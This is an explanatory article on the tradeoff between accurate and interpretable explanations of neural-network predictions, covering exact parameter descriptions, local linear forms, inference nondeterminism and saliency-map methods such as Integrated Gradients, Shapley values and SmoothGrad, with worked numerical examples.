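# Accurate versus interpretable explanations of model predictions: exact parameters and saliency maps

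## What counts as an accurate and as an interpretable explanation

An explanation of a model's prediction describes how the model got from a particular input to a particular output. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) traces much of the work on such explanations to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors at recognising objects in photographs, using calculations too long and complex for people to follow. Automated systems now help to diagnose patients, assess loan applications and recommend jail sentences. People who build these systems, or who have to live with their decisions, want explanations that are both correct about the model and understandable, but these two aims often conflict.

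### One prediction, explained twice

The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* includes a photograph of a dog next to a copy of the book. Molnar gave the photograph to VGG-16, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its top answer was "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. We want to explain why the network gave that answer.

One way to explain a prediction is to give the whole calculation behind it. A *model* is a mathematical function, and its *input* here is the photograph, stored as a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel. The *architecture* specifies which multiplications and additions to do and in which order, with blanks for certain numbers. The *parameters* are the numbers that fill the blanks. A training procedure, not a person, sets them by searching for values that minimise some measure of error, such as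 the number of labelled examples the model gets wrong (Weld and Bansal, 2018, *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*). A *forward pass* runs the whole calculation on the photograph. It produces one *output score* per category, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities.

Anyone who has the architecture, the parameters and the photograph can repeat the forward pass and get "greyhound, 35%" again. An example in the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, shows that this takes only a few lines of code. The same person can also crop out the book and run the model again to see exactly what it predicts. But the full computation is too long for a person to read. For ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, PyTorch lists 25,557,032 parameters and about 4.09 billion arithmetic operations per image. Someone who did one operation a second without stopping would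 need roughly 130 years for one photograph.

The other answer is a *saliency map*, a heatmap of how strongly the score depends on each part of the photograph. In the simplest version, which Bau describes, a researcher covers a small patch of the photograph with a grey square, records how far the score for the category drops, and repeats this across the whole photograph, then colours each spot by the size of the drop. For a photograph that a network classified as "Pomeranian", the map showed that the score depended very strongly on the dog's face. This takes hundreds of forward passes, so many methods instead use the *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as each input value changes slightly. If making one pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the greyhound score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, though methods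 differ in how they use it.

A heatmap takes a second or two to read, and it gives the reader something to try, such as covering the bright region. But the reader can't use it to recompute the 35% or work out what the model will do with the next photograph. Heatmaps can also differ by method. Molnar shows three, each from a different method, for the same network's prediction on the same photograph of a dog. Two highlight the dog, along with some odd patches around the book, while the third, from a method called Grad-CAM, highlights only the area of the book.

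### Two qualities and the curve between them

An explanation is *accurate* to the extent that it correctly describes how the model produced its output, whether or not it sounds convincing. It is *interpretable* to the extent that a given person can follow it and use it, for example to predict what the model does next. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make nearly the same distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, between "explanation accuracy" and being "meaningful" to the intended recipient. They also warn against confusing the accuracy of an explanation with the accuracy of a decision. For example, the network VGG-16 classified a photograph of an octopus as an eel, with a probability of 70%. An accurate explanation of that output describes how the network arrived at "eel", even though the classification is wrong.

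The tradeoff here is between an explanation's accuracy and its interpretability, for an existing, unchanged model. The better-known tradeoff concerns which model to build. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes it as a tradeoff between predictive and descriptive accuracy. A model simple enough to read may predict less well, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that it has to.

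*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes the conflict as one between interpretability and "completeness", which is its term for what is called accuracy above. Accuracy is the safer word because "completeness" is also the name of a specific mathematical property of some saliency maps. The paper points out that revealing all of a neural network's mathematical operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation, though researchers dispute whether such a list explains anything. The most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret, and the descriptions that people find easiest often have little predictive power.

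Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum accuracy, rather than at one point on it. Their example of a method that permits this is LIME, which runs a model on many altered copies of an input and then fits a weighted sum, with a variable number of terms, to the model's outputs. A sum with five hundred terms may match the model better than one with five, but far fewer people will read it. Researchers can plot a curve by measuring how closely the sum agrees with the model at each length. The curves for two methods may well cross, in which case one method is better for short explanations and the other for long ones.

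Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but this leaves open what tools that person has. Someone with a computer can use the full list of parameters to anticipate everything the model will do, while someone with only a pencil can anticipate almost nothing. The usefulness of the exact description therefore depends on the reader's tools, although its accuracy doesn't.

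Weld and Bansal put the conflict more strongly, writing that a full trace of a deep network's prediction would be much too complex to understand, "but any simplification sacrifices accuracy". This seems to conflate two kinds of loss, since a short explanation can leave things out or get things wrong. The grey-square map of the Pomeranian correctly shows that covering the face lowers the score, but it omits everything about what the network does with a face. It becomes false only when a viewer takes it to mean more, for example that the network recognises all Pomeranians by their faces. Phillips and colleagues allow for harmless omissions, accepting that a simple explanation may lack detail and still suit its audience. Gilpin and colleagues set a limit, considering it unethical to present a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

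Publishing every parameter does not make a model transparent either, in the sense used in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people extract after training and which often leave the model's workings obscure. His strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in "reasonable time". He grants that "reasonable" is vague, but human patience varies by only a few orders of magnitude, and 130 years is outside that range. A second test is whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, which one parameter out of 25 million generally lacks. By the same standards, Lipton argues that very long lists of rules, deep decision trees and linear models with huge numbers of inputs can all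 be less transparent than a compact neural network, despite their better reputation.

Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations. Their advantage is that they don't require changing the model or reducing its performance. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, and that such explanations can mislead. When colleges have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", the explanation has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He fears that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users might, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

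### Plausible is not the same as faithful

The standard terms for this danger come from research on language. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Faithfulness is the same as accuracy, but plausibility differs from interpretability because a person can understand an explanation without believing it.

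A developer can easily produce plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful, by training a second model on explanations written by people and showing its output next to the first model's predictions. The output will sound like human reasons because it imitates them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this type, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

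A viewer cannot reliably spot an inaccurate saliency map by judging whether it looks sensible. Of the three maps of the dog, the Grad-CAM map looks wrong because it highlights the area around a book, which is no part of a greyhound. But a viewer who rejects it for that reason is comparing it with how people recognise dogs, not with how VGG-16 does. If the network did rely on that area, the Grad-CAM map is accurate, and the two sensible-looking maps make the network seem better than it is. Molnar concedes that there is no ground truth to settle the matter. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

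An explanation can demonstrably help people and still be unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that marks the words a text classifier supposedly relied on. It marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking markings and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though every marking misrepresents what the classifier relied on. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of the same effect.

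People can also find an explanation convincing when it is inaccurate. Weld and Bansal cite experiments in which people preferred a simple explanation to a more complicated one even when the complicated one was more probable, and others in which just presenting an explanation for a claim made people think the claim was more likely to be true. Newer kinds of explanation, such as the reasoning that language models write before an answer, have the same weakness. This reasoning often reads like a valid derivation, but according to *State over Tokens* (2025) it can omit factors that influenced the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. By that standard, a viewer's sense that a picture looks right is not an adequate check.

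It isn't obvious what an explanation should be checked against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly and researchers have to rely on proxies that may give conflicting results. In one sense this is too pessimistic, because anyone who has the parameters can record every number in the forward pass. But nobody can read a reason in human terms, such as "it saw a long snout", off those numbers. Different proxies also build in different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests rely on the assumption that two models that always make the same predictions must reason in the same way. But a program that computes 2(x + y) and one that computes 2x + 2y always give the same result through different steps. An explanation that correctly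 described each program's steps would fail such a test.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than as yes or no. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will deviate from what the model did on some inputs, and a critic who looks for those inputs will find them. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

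### Which reader, and which question

Interpretability also varies, but from person to person. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", and list what might differ between people. A doctor at a bedside has very little time, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on the same model. Experts may prefer a larger explanation that agrees with what they know over a small, cryptic one. Some people want the reasons for a single decision, such as a rejected loan, while others want to understand the model's general patterns, perhaps to look for bias.

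The best explanation depends on the question being asked, even when the reader and the prediction stay the same. Weld and Bansal describe a classifier that labelled a picture "indigo bunting", a blue bird. If someone asks why it didn't choose another bird, such as a chickadee, the blue colour is a good answer. If they ask why it didn't choose a pair of denim trousers, the colour doesn't help, and the explanation should mention the wings and beak. A single heatmap of the picture therefore can't be the best answer to both questions.

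An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The customer was later told that her credit standing was very good. This was easy to understand but, in the view of the Vienna court that referred the case, contrary to the facts, since the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Weld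 and Bansal propose much the same standard for models in general, and call a model interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input feature will change the output. They consider this a better criterion than Lipton's step-by-step simulation. It is also less demanding, since a person may be able to predict the effect of a change without being able to work out the output itself.

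## The exact description: architecture, parameters and input

An exact description is easiest to examine in a network small enough to print. The network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one *hidden unit*, a value that the network computes on the way from input to output:

f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

*ReLU* is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this form to show how gradients can miss inputs that matter.

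The architecture is a list of steps: multiply each input by a number, add the products and a constant, apply ReLU, multiply the result by another number and add another constant. The five parameters are the numbers and constants used in these steps. The hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and constant 1, and the output has weight −1 and constant 1. An input, such as (2, 1), completes the exact description. The hidden value is then 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, ReLU changes it to 0, and the output is 1 − 0 = 1.

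Whenever x1 + x2 is above 1, the hidden value is negative and ReLU gives zero. The network then reduces to a simpler formula, its *local linear form*, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

f(x1, x2) = 0·x1 + 0·x2 + 1

This formula gives the network's exact output at every input whose sum exceeds 1, including (2, 1) and (5, 40). A different formula applies when the sum is below 1.

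| Step | Input (2, 1) | Input (0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value, 1 − x1 − x2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output | 1 | 0.5 |
| Local linear form | 0·x1 + 0·x2 + 1 | 1·x1 + 1·x2 + 0 |

The network adds its inputs and caps the total at 1. At (2, 1), its local linear form has a weight of 0 on each input and a constant of 1. This form is accurate for small changes, since moving to (2.1, 1) leaves the output at 1. Larger changes can still affect the output, and setting both inputs to 0 lowers it to 0. A network that ignored its inputs and always gave 1 would have the same local linear form at (2, 1). Saliency maps that use the gradient can't distinguish the two networks at this point either, because the gradient consists of the two zero weights.

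### The pattern of active units

Larger networks arrange many hidden units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's values as its input. A unit is *active* on a given input if ReLU receives a positive number there, and inactive otherwise. ReLU in effect multiplies the value of an active unit by 1 and that of an inactive unit by 0. Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and constants of a single hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ those of the output, and D a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each active unit and zeros everywhere else. The output for input x is then

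W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket on the right contains the weights of the local linear form, and the second contains its constant. In the small network, D is 0 at (2, 1), so only b₂ = 1 remains. At (0.3, 0.2), D is 1, so each weight is (−1)·(−1) = 1 and the constant is (−1)·1 + 1 = 0.

A deeper network needs one such substitution per layer. A small enough change to the input doesn't change which units are active, so the formula stays the same, unless some unit's value was exactly zero. Inputs that give a unit a value of exactly zero form only the thin boundaries between regions with different formulas, so every ReLU network is exactly linear near almost every input. For a classifier, this applies to the output scores, not the probabilities.

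*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, a method based on this fact. OpenBox records which units are active and multiplies out the weights and the constant in closed form, with no sampling or fitting. The paper also proves that all inputs with the same pattern of active units form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. This is because each unit's value is a weighted sum of the inputs once the pattern is fixed, so the condition that a unit is active is a linear inequality.

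LIME explains a model with weighted sums that only approximate it. In a comparison with OpenBox on two small image classifiers, LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1 although they were meant to be probabilities. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image because OpenBox does the network's own arithmetic in a different order.

An exact formula can still be hard to read. For a network that distinguished ankle boots from bags, a picture of the weights clearly highlighted the boot's ankle and heel. For coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart, the picture was cluttered. Chu and colleagues got clearer pictures by training a new network with restrictions on its weights, and its test accuracy was almost the same (86.7% against 86.8%). However, those pictures explain only the new network.

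### How far one formula reaches

A network with 22 hidden units has 2²², or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns of activity. Chu and colleagues trained such a network on 20,000 points in a plane and found only 266 patterns. Units in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, so most combinations never occur. Listing every formula is therefore feasible for a very small network.

An image's formula often does not apply even to the most similar image. Chu and colleagues took 600 test images from each of their two clothing tasks and compared each image's formula with that of its nearest neighbour. The weights pointed in exactly the same direction for only about half of the images, even though the networks had just ten hidden units. A photograph classifier has far more units, so probably hardly any two photographs share a formula. VGG-16, the network that predicted "greyhound", takes 150,528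 colour values as input, so its local linear formula for the greyhound score has 150,528 weights. To know where the formula stops being valid, a reader would also need a condition for every hidden unit, although some of these conditions are redundant.

The exact formula for a model's output can change abruptly even where the output does not. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the output is 0, and the formula assigns 0 to both the input and the constant. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, and the formula assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the constant. Both descriptions are exact, but a reader who had seen only the first would not expect the second.

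Language models are a harder case because they mostly use smooth curves instead of ReLU, so they have no regions where they are exactly linear. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtained a linear form for one input at a time by freezing part of the calculation. Swish, a common curve, multiplies a number z by a second number that depends on z. At z = 2, the second number is about 0.881 and the result is about 1.762. Golden holds 0.881 fixed and treats the step as 0.881·z, which gives the same result. Similar freezing works for the other nonlinear steps. The model then reduces to one matrix for each *token*, a word or piece of a word that it processes as a unit. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, applying these matrices to their tokens and summing the results reproduced the output with an error of about one part in a million.

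However, many formulas can match at a single point. The formula 0·z + 1.762 is also right at z = 2, as are infinitely many others. A ReLU network's local linear form stays right when the input changes a little, but the frozen formula, 0.881·z, does not. If z rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by about 0.109, but the frozen formula rises by only 0.088. Golden acknowledges that the matrices become "extremely different" a short distance away, but replies that this matters less for language models, whose inputs jump from one token to another without taking the values in between. That is a fair point about nearby inputs, but a user who changes one word still needs a new set of matrices. In a small Llama model, each matrix has more than nine million entries. Golden summarises the matrices by extracting their main directions and looking up the closest words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin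 is the", these included "bridge", "Marin" and the predicted word "most", along with words that had no clear connection to the prompt.

### Size, missing names and single inputs

An exact description is unreadable mostly because of its size. Gilpin and colleagues estimate that a ResNet, the family that includes ResNet-50, uses about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations to process an image. Current language models are far larger. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), about 20,000 times as many as the ResNet. Its weights are open, meaning anyone can download the parameters. Many companies keep their models' parameters secret, which leaves outsiders without an exact description.

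Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network. Its predecessor, Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Using only some of the parameters shortens the calculation, but the reader still has to follow 41 billion numbers, and which parameters are active can differ from one token to the next.

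A large network is also hard to understand because its parameters come without names for the values they compute. In the two-input network, a person can name the hidden value "how far the total falls short of 1", which makes the network easy to understand. According to Gilpin and colleagues, a ResNet has about 100 layers, and each computes between 64 and 2,048 values at every position in the image. Reading its parameters is like reading a computer program in which someone has replaced every variable name with a number. A unit may also respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a name that fits one photograph can be wrong for another. Researchers have tried to split the parameters into pieces that are easier to name.

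A complete record of the intermediate values also covers only one input. Someone who worked through the greyhound photograph would know every value that led to 35%, but would have to start again for a photograph of a different dog. Although the parameters apply to all inputs, the reader generally has to run the network to learn what they imply for a new one.

### Same parameters, same prompt, different output

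Architecture, parameters and input don't fully determine a computer's output, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and runs the two-input network on (10,000, −10,000). The inputs add up to 0, so the correct output is 0. If the computer starts with 1 and subtracts 10,000, it gets −9,999, which it rounds to −10,000. Adding 10,000 then gives a hidden value of 0 and an output of 1. If it adds the two inputs together first, it gets a hidden value of 1 and the correct output.

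Real computers keep more digits, but large models often use short number formats to save memory and time. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, 1.00012 becomes exactly 1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this rounding affects language models at *temperature zero*, a setting at which the model always chooses the most probable next token, so chance should play no part. They ran the same models and questions on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and *batch size*, the number of requests processed together. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation vanished. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them, and on a set of 500 problems the standard deviation was about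 1 point.

Small errors have such large effects because the two most likely tokens are sometimes almost tied. In one of the paper's examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model predicts all later tokens from a different text.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a language model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8.

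Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues pointed to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab replied that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, and that a language model's forward pass normally contains no step that depends on which thread finishes first. It attributed the differences to the batch size, because the software adds numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and a user can't control how many other people are using the server. When the company fixed the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which strongly supports its explanation, at least for that system. Yuan and colleagues' results don't contradict that explanation, since they varied the batch size too.

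Fixing the order slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option added to SGLang, widely used software for running language models. The variation still occurs in ordinary use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that produce different text when run alone than when run in a batch.

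Above temperature zero, the computer draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeating the draw also requires the *random seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes the draw but not the rounding. An exact description of a real run therefore includes the number format, the order of operations and, if the temperature is above zero, the seed.

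These additions often make no practical difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding could alter the last digits of the greyhound's 35%, but it could change the top answer only if another category had almost the same score. Near-ties are much more likely to come up when a language model writes thousands of tokens.

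### Is a list of parameters an explanation?

Some philosophers think that a full list of parameters explains a prediction, however long the list is. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, defend this view using the example of a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain why it put an image in a category, they would list the architecture, every weight and the input values, and add the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The category can then be deduced from this information. This fits a standard account from the 1940s, in which explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one general law. The weights serve as the law, since they apply to every image. Erasmus and colleagues argue that three other established accounts of explanation, based on statistics, causes and mechanisms,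 also apply to neural networks.

Their main claim is that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being an explanation. One can explain why a steel bearing rolls across a table by saying that magnets attract iron and that someone has brought a magnet close. Adding the distance, the friction and more detailed laws of magnetism makes the explanation harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws and facts.

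Others hold that explanations are for someone, a view Erasmus and colleagues associate with philosophers including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. On this view, if a list of weights gives its audience no understanding of the output, it has not explained the output to them. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding requires both an explanation and something in the person, such as the ability to grasp it. An engineer may understand a text that baffles a radiologist, and it would be odd if the text counted as an explanation only when the engineer read it. They add that people can explain things they don't yet understand, and that doing so is part of learning.

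This reply doesn't settle the matter, because even if understanding requires an explanation, there may be no explanation where nobody could understand it. A student who recites a proof without following it relies on other people who do follow it, but nobody follows 50 million weights.

The full list can also include details that are irrelevant to a single prediction. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a well-known case of irrelevance, in which someone explains why salt dissolved by saying that it was "hexed" and that all salt dissolves. They accept that mentioning the hex makes the explanation worse, but deny that the complexity of accurate networks is irrelevant in the same way. However, in the two-input network at (2, 1), the output weight of −1 multiplies a zero, so changing it to −1,000 would not change the output. The exact description includes this weight without indicating that it has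 no effect on the prediction.

Both sides agree that the list is accurate and that hardly anyone can understand it, so they disagree partly about what "explanation" means. The definition matters more in law. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice in effect held that an explanation must be understandable to the person receiving it.

The view of Erasmus and colleagues has a practical advantage for researchers because it treats the exact description as the explanation that simpler ones have to match. They define *interpretation* as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they class heatmaps as interpretations that are approximate and local, meaning that they cover a single case. By that definition, the local linear form of a ReLU network is local but exact, although its 150,528 weights are not much easier to understand unless someone draws them as a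 picture.

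## How saliency maps are computed and what they leave out

In its original version, a gradient saliency map is a picture of the weights in a network's local linear form. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew such pictures in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

An *attribution* gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number that should reflect how much the feature contributed to the output. A saliency map is an attribution shown as an image. The network alone doesn't determine how to divide the output among the features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many divisions are possible, because there are as many unknown numbers as features and only one output to constrain them. Each method therefore adds its own rule for choosing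 a division.

### Gradient and gradient times input

The gradient method gives feature i the number

∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the score of one category. A backward pass gives three gradients per pixel, for red, green and blue, so Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three. They use the score instead of the probability because a category's probability can also rise when the scores of other categories fall.

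Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per photograph, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from category labels, not object locations, so the maps contain information about where objects are.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", but the network may also rely on pixels with small gradients. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the output has almost levelled off, which is known as *saturation*.

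*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a ReLU network, the product of a feature's value and its gradient is the feature's term in the local linear form, so all the products plus the constant add up to the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the product can address saturation. It doesn't in the example above, where the product is 1 × 0.034, the same as the gradient alone.

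### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Three other methods compare the actual input with a *baseline*, a reference input such as a black image. The simplest is *occlusion*, the grey-square method from the Pomeranian example. It gives a feature or patch the number

f(x) − f(x with that patch replaced)

This measures what happens when one patch disappears and everything else stays.

*Integrated Gradients* follows the output along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

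(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the software blends the baseline image into the input image in equal steps, typically 20 to 300, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's value in the input minus its value in the baseline.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of the gradient for that feature times the rate at which the feature is changing. Adding up these rates over the path gives the total change in the output, and each feature's attribution is its part of that sum. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient is the same everywhere, so feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Adebayo and colleagues print half this amount, which must be a mistake, since the halves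 would add up to only half the change.

The choice of baseline affects the result of Integrated Gradients. If the baseline is black, every pure black pixel in the photograph gets an attribution of exactly 0, even if the network relies on black fur. Sarpong and Commey use the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), the method gives (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second input differs from the baseline.

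*Shapley values* come from a 1953 result in game theory. Suppose the features join one at a time in random order, starting from the baseline. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which the output rises when it joins:

Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features are added before i. Shapley values also satisfy completeness.

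Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features requires 2ᵈ model outputs, which is about a million for 20 features and infeasible for the pixels of a photograph. SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, reduces the computation. Its best-known version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does. It weights the sets so that the fitted numbers would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every set.

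Shapley values also require a definition of an "absent" feature. One definition gives absent features their baseline values. Another averages the output over the values that the absent features usually take, given the features that are present. Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's annual income and ignores monthly income, which is also on the form. Monthly income gets a Shapley value of 0 under the first definition. Under the second, it gets the same Shapley value as annual income, because each figure can be inferred from the other. Both results are calculated correctly, but only the first reflects what the model uses.

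### Five attributions for one prediction

The two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) adds its inputs and caps the total at 1. Its output is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The table shows the results of applying the five methods described above to the prediction at (2, 1).

| Method | x1 | x2 | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast the output changes if this input changes slightly |
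| Gradient times input | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | This input's term in the local linear form |
| Occlusion | 1 − f(0, 1) = 0 | 1 − f(2, 0) = 0 | How far the output falls if only this input becomes 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 | 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 | This input's part of the rise as both inputs grow in proportion |
| Shapley value | (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 | (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 | The average rise when this input joins in random order |

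Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path (2α, α), where the inputs add up to 3α. The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 1/3, when the total reaches the cap, and 0 after that, so the average gradient is 1/3. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) includes a formula for a network with one hidden unit that gives the same result. The formula divides the total change in the output in proportion to each input's weighted change, which here is 2 to 1.

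To compute the Shapley values, we add the two inputs in each possible order. If x1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to f(2, 0) = 1, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to f(0, 1) = 1, and x1 then adds nothing. Each input therefore adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other.

All five results are correct. Small changes to the inputs leave the output at 1, and so does removing either input, because the other one is enough to reach the cap. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both divide the output's rise from 0 to 1 between the inputs, and differ only in how they divide it. Mistakes come from confusing what the numbers measure, for example taking the 2/3 to mean that removing x1 would lower the output by 2/3.

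The number of steps also affects the result. With ten equal steps, Integrated Gradients computes an average gradient of 0.3 and gives (0.6, 0.3), which adds up to 0.9 instead of 1. The gap is a sign that more steps are needed. With a single step, taken at the input itself, the method gives (0, 0), and it is the same as gradient times input when the baseline is zero.

### SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

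Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and Bhusal and colleagues still describe them as "noisy and unstable" in 2026. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

(1/N) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + noise)

SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is on average near the input, and the user chooses how large an area to average over. In the two-input network at (2, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never brings the total below 1, so SmoothGrad gives practically (0, 0). With a standard deviation of 1, about 8% of the noisy copies have a total below 1, and the result is about (0.08, 0.08).

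The name "SmoothGrad" also covers two formulas. Adebayo and colleagues average the gradients with their signs, as above, while Sarpong and Commey average the absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the average of the original model's outputs at nearby points. The absolute version has no such interpretation.

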